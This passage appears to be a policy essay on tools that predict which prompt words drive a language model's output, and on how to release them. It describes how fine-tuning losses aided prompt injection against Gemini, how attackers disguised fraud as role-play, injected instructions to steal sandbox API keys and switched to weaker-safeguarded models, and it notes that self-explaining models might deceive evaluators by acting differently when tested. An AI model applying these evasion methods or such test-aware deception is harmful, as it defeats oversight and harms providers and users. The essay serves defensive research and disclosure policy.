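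Google seems to have decided more firmly against returning token probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum why these models didn't return them when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended, but it gave no reason.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) suggests one possible reason. It used ordinary access to commercial interfaces to reconstruct a model's final layer, the table of numbers that converts its last hidden state into a score for every token. For two of OpenAI's smaller models, this cost less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make such extraction harder. An attacker could not learn from the final layer which words of a prompt matter, because it contains no information about how the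 prompt produced the hidden state. But restricting token probabilities also makes sensitivity harder to measure.

### Training loss from fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning services let customers train a provider's model further on their own examples. The services report a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts those examples. For a single example, the loss is essentially the score L that GCG lowers.

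Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found in *Fun-tuning* that the losses reported by Google's service were a noisy but usable guide for writing prompt injections against Gemini. The attacks succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time on a standard benchmark and transferred between Gemini models at fairly high rates. The researchers wanted the attacks to produce only the attacker's chosen output, without the warnings that Gemini sometimes gives about suspicious instructions.

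This is the clearest documented case of a commercial interface helping with prompt attacks. The losses measured how the target responded to a whole prompt and did not predict which tokens to change. In the earlier experiments where random candidates did about as well as gradients, most of the attacks' success came from measuring L exactly. If that holds more generally, an interface that reveals L gives an attacker much of the advantage that access to the weights would.

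Labunets and colleagues reported the attack to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted some of the service's training settings and set a minimum of four examples per batch, so that users could no longer match a reported loss to a single input. The researchers consider the underlying problem hard to fix, because honest customers need the same settings and losses to check their training. The jobs used for the attack also looked just like ordinary ones to the provider.

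OpenAI's fine-tuning service also reports training and validation losses, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by the software company Tessl. OpenAI is closing the self-serve version, however. Its *Deprecations* page states that organizations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026 and that existing customers will not be able to start new training from January 6, 2027. The page gives no security reason. The closure will also remove the obvious way for outsiders to train a copy of an OpenAI model to explain itself. They will be left with explainers based on other models, which were usually less accurate.

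### Reasoning, refusals and citations

A model's written reasoning can mention which part of a request led to a refusal, or which of two conflicting instructions the model will follow. But according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, its interface doesn't show the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization. The interface can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the model can use in later turns but the developer can't read. A user who asks such a model to explain its last answer could therefore get an explanation that draws on the hidden reasoning. This might matter, because in tests by Kang and colleagues, a target's diagnosis of failed attacks was less useful without its reasoning.

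Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's interface also discards stored reasoning if someone edits an earlier part of the conversation. OpenAI describes its rules for discarding reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. This rule also prevents a useful way of measuring sensitivity, rewriting one sentence of a prompt while keeping the model's later reasoning fixed. Deleting a whole message doesn't trigger the rule, so coarser measurements are still possible.

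Anthropic's interface for its Claude models similarly returns a reference to the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of finding a way to turn these references back into text, and says it is introducing new defences. As in the 2024 extraction research, the aim was to copy part of the model, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either company was looking for words that trigger refusals.

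When a model gives a reason for refusing, users can read it in the reply without a special interface. OpenAI's interface has a separate field for refusals, but its reference page lists no field that identifies which words caused the refusal. Developers can also request the results of a moderation check on the input and the output. Those results could show how one classifier reacts to an edit, although OpenAI may run other checks whose results it doesn't return.

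One incident in Anthropic's report shows how a user can learn from a model's objection which wording to change. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic was running a propaganda campaign through a local radio station and used Claude to help write criteria for scoring the staff's articles. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the criteria, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms without further help and kept the scoring.

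Citations give information about whole documents. If a model cites a web page, its answer probably drew on that page, so someone who plants text there could use citations to test whether the model reads it. OpenAI's interface has a field for them. But a citation is weak evidence of influence, since the model might have given the same answer without the page. A page it doesn't cite might also have changed the answer.

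### Methods in real incidents

Most published threat reports are about people using AI to commit other crimes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that uses AI to alter its behaviour while it runs, and the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers using AI on an industrial scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) and its February 2026 successor describe groups that combined several AI models with more traditional tools. Many of the individual tasks, such as translating a message or debugging code, look harmless, so these users may never need a jailbreak.

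Attacks on the models themselves get less attention. Google (2026) wrote in February that it had not seen advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled and usually state-backed hackers, directly attack leading models or generative AI products, but that private companies had frequently tried to extract models. Google also described Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. A seller like this could spread the cost of an elaborate search over many customers, so it would have more reason than most attackers to invest in better predictions.

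Anthropic's September 2026 report gives much more detail about how people got around safeguards. A common approach was to hide the purpose of the work. One company used Claude to run fake dating profiles, and Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. The company's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. No single conversation revealed the fraud, so ranking the words in a prompt would not have helped the operator.

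The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up when the safeguards interfered. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Attackers who can get what they want from other models gain less from better attacks on the best-defended one.

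Criminals have also used prompt injection in real attacks. A Russian-speaking group planted instructions in a sandbox that an AI company used for automated evaluations, and through them obtained the sandbox's credentials, including API keys, the codes that identify paying customers to AI providers. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one method that had worked and adapting it slightly to each target. It hoped to access an unreleased Claude model but failed. In other cases, attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services that pass their customers' requests on to several AI models.

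In the incident most like an automated search, an AI developer that Anthropic doesn't name sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but a few techniques worked, and the developer used them in a larger campaign. This trial and error was optimization in a loose sense, but Anthropic's account mentions no gradients, attribution scores or other predictions of which words mattered.

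The developer might not have bothered with predictions, because the savings calculated earlier in the cost model matter little to attackers with many queries to spare. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges in a campaign by Alibaba between May and July 2026, of which 12,000 test requests would be less than 0.01%. Thousands of fake accounts also weaken per-customer query limits. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, which left the keys' owners with the bill and made the activity look like theirs.

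Anthropic also describes a suspected Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, then modify the malware until the products no longer did. The agents were changing code to evade conventional security software, so this was not a prompt attack. It does show that attackers will automate trial and error against a detector they can test freely.

### What threat reports miss

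Providers can report only what they notice. Someone who develops an attack on an open model searches on their own hardware, so the provider of the final target sees only the finished text. Apparent nonsense in that text might suggest that a program such as GCG wrote it, but fluent text gives no such clue. Using attribution leaves even less evidence, because an attacker can rank the words of a prompt offline and then edit it by hand.

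Providers are also more likely to detect inefficient attacks. Suppose each suspicious request has a one in 1,000 chance of being noticed. A campaign of 12,000 requests would almost certainly be noticed, while an attack that needed only 20 would be noticed about 2% of the time. If accurate predictions did let some attackers succeed with very few requests, those attackers would be the least likely to appear in a threat report.

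Providers then choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found rather than typical ones, and says it included only a small sample of the techniques used to extract Claude's reasoning. Publishing a working technique could help other attackers, so providers have particular reason to leave out the details most relevant to input sensitivity. Anthropic also competes with the developers it accuses of copying its models, and outsiders can't easily check its counts.

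Because Anthropic prefers to report novel cases, the absence of gradients and attribution from its report is some evidence that attackers don't use them. A criminal group that used either to break a leading model would be an obvious case to include. Anthropic writes that none of the cyber operations in the report depended on an entirely new technique, and that the attackers used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and phishing. This is better evidence that attackers can do serious harm without predictions of input sensitivity than that nobody uses them.

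Larger collections of cases have a similar problem. In June 2026, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the preceding year, including only those with enough detail for a full assessment. It sorted their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques that isn't designed to record how someone found the wording of a jailbreak.

Reports from people who openly look for jailbreaks might fill part of this gap. Anthropic has invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, and notes that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. A standard description could also record how many queries the search took, what access the researcher had and whether any tool suggested which words to change.

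## What to release, to whom and when

One project on input sensitivity can produce a paper, attribution code, a trained self-explainer, a gradient predictor and an attack tool with a record of what worked. Some of these would help attackers much more than others, so a single release decision for the whole project would probably be wrong for part of it. The researchers can instead release each one separately, at different times and to different people.

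### The marginal-risk test

A sensible first question is what a release would add to what attackers already have. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for answering this question for models with public weights. An assessor names a specific threat, then estimates how serious it is without the release and how well existing defences handle it. The assessor next looks for evidence that the release makes the threat worse, considers how easily defenders could deal with the increase, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most past research on misuse was too weak to show how much risk open models add.

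How much a ranking helps an attacker depends on how well they could guess the important words without it. In the cost model's main example, a free ranking saves about 44 tries for someone who edits at random, but only about six for someone who can already guess many of those words.

One objection to the test is that small increases add up. If five successive tools each cut the number of tries an attacker needs by a fifth, each looks like a minor improvement on the last, but together they cut it by about two-thirds. An assessor can partly correct for this by also comparing each release with what attackers had at a fixed earlier date.

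### What each kind of release adds

Releasing attribution code helps attackers very little. Programs that delete words or compute gradients have been public for years, and anyone who can run a model can write a simple version. Defences such as CausalArmor and image masking depend on the same calculations, so withholding the code would mostly hurt defenders.

Findings vary in how much they help an attacker. An attacker can do nothing with the fact that a trained Qwen3-8B predicts the effect of a hint correctly 83% of the time. The ten words that Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita found most effective at lowering refusals would be more useful, but a paper can report the size of such an effect without printing the words. With other findings, it is harder to publish the useful part without the harmful part. Ben-Tov and colleagues used one discovery about attention to build both a defence and a stronger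 version of GCG, and a reader who knows about the defence could probably work out the attack.

Only someone with the target model's weights can use a gradient predictor, and Ciosek and colleagues write that it is specific to one model, layer, objective and kind of prompt. Retraining it can take only a few minutes, so withholding the trained predictor after publishing the method would give almost no protection. The important decision is whether to publish the method, which speeds up a search that people with the weights can already run.

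Attack tools help attackers the most, because they replace skill. Anyone who downloads GPTFuzzer, for example, also gets the human-written templates that seemed to explain much of its success. Existing tools also make it easier to build better ones, as the library of published attacks did for the coding agents in *Claudini*.

Defenders would lose a lot if researchers kept attack tools private. The attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that many published defences were much less safe than weak tests had made them look. People choosing a defence need strong attacks to find out how safe it is.

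Researchers can also decide separately whether to release a tool and whether to release its output. Someone with no skill can paste in an attack text that works but has no use for a success rate. Dziemian and colleagues published only competition attacks that had failed on every closed model, which gave other researchers real examples to study without giving anyone a working attack on those models.

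### The case for and against openness

Supporters of publishing everything argue that defences need testing and that attackers will find the methods anyway. Zou and colleagues justified publishing GCG in full partly by the second reason. They wrote that the method was easy to implement, resembled earlier published work and would be within reach of any dedicated team.

That argument is stronger for dedicated teams than for everyone else. The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report mostly used familiar methods, which suggests that many people use whatever methods are available. A packaged tool could reach attackers who would never have built one. But many of the attackers in the report did serious harm without such a tool, so having one might not have helped them much.

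Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) approach this more generally in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publication helps attackers more if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have got it. It helps defenders more if it leads people to work on a solution, and if a good solution exists and can spread easily. They warn against copying the norms of computer security, where disclosure often favours defence because a company can write a patch and send it to its users, whereas many harmful uses of AI have no equivalent of a patch.

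Prompt attacks are an intermediate case. A provider can change a model it hosts, but the change may be slow and incomplete. Google took about five months to restrict its fine-tuning service after Labunets and colleagues reported their attack, and the restrictions may not have solved the underlying problem. If people have already downloaded a model, even a good fix may never reach most copies.

Open models are harder to repair, which seems to be a reason for more caution with tools for them. But the marginal-risk test suggests less caution, because anyone with the weights can already measure a model's sensitivity directly, so most of that risk came with the release of the weights.

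The framework doesn't set a weight for each factor, and two careful people could fill it in differently. For example, they would have to guess what a criminal group has already worked out, because nobody outside the group knows.

Staged release is a compromise that OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over about nine months while it watched for misuse. This approach lets the developer stop if something goes wrong and gives defenders a head start. Gated access, a related approach, limits a tool to approved users. If a company chooses those users, it might prefer testers who are unlikely to embarrass it, and small research groups may not get in at all. Gated access also stops working if the weights leak.

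Others would publish the results but withhold the working tool. This gives readers most of the scientific benefit, but they can't easily check the results. Ahad and colleagues, for instance, rebuilt the CausalArmor score from its published description to test it. A rebuilt version may differ from the original, which makes criticism easier to dismiss. Attackers can also rebuild a withheld tool, and coding agents have made this much easier, so withholding code probably delays them less than it did a few years ago.

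### What researchers have done

Li and colleagues published the code for their self-explainers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab where four of the five researchers worked, also put trained explainers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In July 2026, its page there listed 14 models, including hint explainers for Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Hugging Face showed 6 recent downloads for each of these two, so hardly anyone seems to have been using them, for attacks or anything else.

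Li and colleagues warn in their impact statement that people might rely too heavily on a model's explanations or trust the model too much. They recommend always checking explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also worry that a model that understands itself better could be better at deception, for example by behaving differently when tested. But they expect self-explanation to help with debugging and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws).

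The statement doesn't discuss outsiders using an explainer to plan prompt attacks. This is understandable, since the experiments involved no attacks, but the paper also suggests training models to name inputs that trigger unwanted behaviour. An explainer that could do this would be much more sensitive to release. Keeping the explainer private would not reduce the deception risk, which comes from training the model.

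Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify address misuse more directly. They acknowledge that their method could make safeguards easier to bypass, but add that the goals of these attacks already existed and that the release is intended to support reproducible safety research. Pointing to existing goals doesn't quite answer the question of marginal risk, because their paper makes those goals easier to achieve. Their measurements are a better answer, because roughly doubling GCG's success rate is a modest gain for someone who already has the weights and the hardware.

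Researchers who attack closed models often tell the provider before publishing. Zou and colleagues informed the companies whose models they had attacked and expected some of the examples in their paper to stop working. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* came out after providers had been given time to respond. At OpenAI's request, it left out the exact size of one model's hidden state, but it still described the method and showed that it worked.

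*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more standardised system for reporting flaws in AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules. Providers would run disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Researchers need this protection because attacking a model usually breaks the provider's terms of service. A central body would pass reports to every company affected, since a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others.

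This system suits a specific flaw, such as a fine-tuning service that reveals too much, better than it suits a general method. With a faster way to search for attacks, there is no single provider to warn and no obvious fix to wait for, so a fixed delay might achieve little. Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. Still, the researchers could report any strong attacks they found with the method and publish the method later.

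### Gated access and embedded evaluators

A provider could offer a self-explainer only to companies that build agents on its models and need to protect them. Anthropic already restricts access to one model in a similar way. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it offers the same underlying model in two forms. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

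Another option is to let outsiders study a tool inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto what the six METR staff publish. It can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

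In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could tell readers this and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers. A rule that lets a company hide dangerous details can therefore also let it hide details that would mainly help its competitors.

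Even so, METR had more freedom than in some earlier work. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post (METR, 2026).

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Including Transluce gives a group that has built self-explainers some access to a closed developer's models.

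Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning and use some of their own tools. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether it got it.

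Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

If these terms applied to a study of input sensitivity, Transluce could report that a released model had weak points while OpenAI kept the exact words confidential. The public would learn nothing about an internal-only model. Building a self-explainer would require training copies of OpenAI's models, which the announced terms don't mention. The pilot also covers OpenAI's alignment tests, not prompt attacks. Transluce would presumably have to ask for a separate project.

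The other assessors' arrangements differ somewhat. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for another test of its monitors. That test would be a good opportunity to check whether predictions of a monitor's sensitivity make the monitor easier to evade.

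Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" for independent evaluators that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of them seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

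Researchers studying input sensitivity probably need permission to run and train copies of a model more than they need internal messages. Others also need to be able to repeat their work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Outsiders can repeat a measurement on Qwen3-8B in an afternoon, but they can't repeat one on a closed model, so they have to trust the evaluators and whatever evidence is left after redaction.

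### An open-model and a closed-model explainer compared

In a hypothetical case, two self-explainers each predict whether removing a given word from a prompt would change its target's reply, and each is correct for 80% of the words it picks out as important. One explains an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the other explains a leading closed model.

The case for releasing this explainer is strong. An attacker can already rank the words of a prompt for the open model by deleting each one in turn. The explainer takes about as much computing and is less accurate, so it gives this attacker almost nothing new. Withholding it also wouldn't stop anyone from building another. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, where models described their own internal features, a model reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with only 0.8% of the training data. But without the explainer, defenders and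 researchers would lose a convenient starting point for studying how such tools work and fail.

The closed-model explainer is a retrained copy of its target, so publishing its weights would release something very close to the closed model itself. Attackers could then compute gradients and test edits offline, which would be a bigger problem for the provider than the explainer's answers. Publishing only a small set of add-on weights, like those in *Introspection Adapters*, would avoid this, but they are useless without the original model.

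The realistic choice is whether to offer the explainer through an interface, and on what terms. The table estimates how many calls an attacker would need on average, using the earlier cost model, in which 4 of the 40 words matter. The first row is for an attacker without the explainer, who uses a free surrogate with a precision of 0.4.

| Source of the ranking | An edit to an important word works 20% of the time | An edit to an important word works 2% of the time |
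|---|---|---|
| Free surrogate | 12.5 | 125 |
| Closed-model explainer, one word per call | 46.25 | 102.5 |
| Closed-model explainer, all words in one call | 7.25 | 63.5 |

If each call covers only one word and counts towards the attacker's limit, the explainer is worse than the surrogate against the easier model and only slightly better against the harder one. If one call ranks the whole prompt, the explainer roughly halves the number of calls against both models. The provider can also see calls to the explainer, so repeatedly asking which words caused a refusal would attract attention, unlike running a surrogate on one's own computer.

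An outsider could try to build a substitute from the closed model's replies, but this may take much more data than the provider would need. In the feature test, a model from another family reached only 24% to 66% of its own final scores with 0.8% of the data, and those final scores were themselves lower. If the same is true of explaining replies, outsiders couldn't easily replace the provider's explainer, which would make it more useful than the open-model explainer to both attackers and defenders.

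Among defenders, companies that build agents on closed models would benefit most. An explainer of the real target might serve them better than the surrogate that CausalArmor uses, though nobody has tested this. These companies mainly want to know whether an outside document caused an action, while a jailbreaker wants to know what caused a refusal. A provider could therefore answer approved customers' questions about actions and decline questions about refusals. This wouldn't fully separate defenders from attackers, because someone writing a prompt injection also wants to know which documents cause actions.

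Such restrictions are possible only if the explainer is a separate service. Li and colleagues hope that models will eventually explain themselves in ordinary conversation, so that people without technical training can use the explanations. Everyone with access to the chatbot would then have access to the explainer. Another reason for caution is that, in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, training models to report on their own replies made most of them easier to attack. Training a separate copy as the explainer would leave the public model unchanged.

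Before deciding, the provider could measure the risk by giving two groups of testers the same requests and the same limit on calls. One group would use a surrogate and the other would use the explainer. If both groups succeeded about equally often, opening the explainer to more customers would add little risk. If the explainer group did much better, the provider could keep the explainer for internal testing and approved defenders, and use the successful attacks to improve the model. Embedded evaluators could run the experiment and publish both success rates without revealing any prompts.
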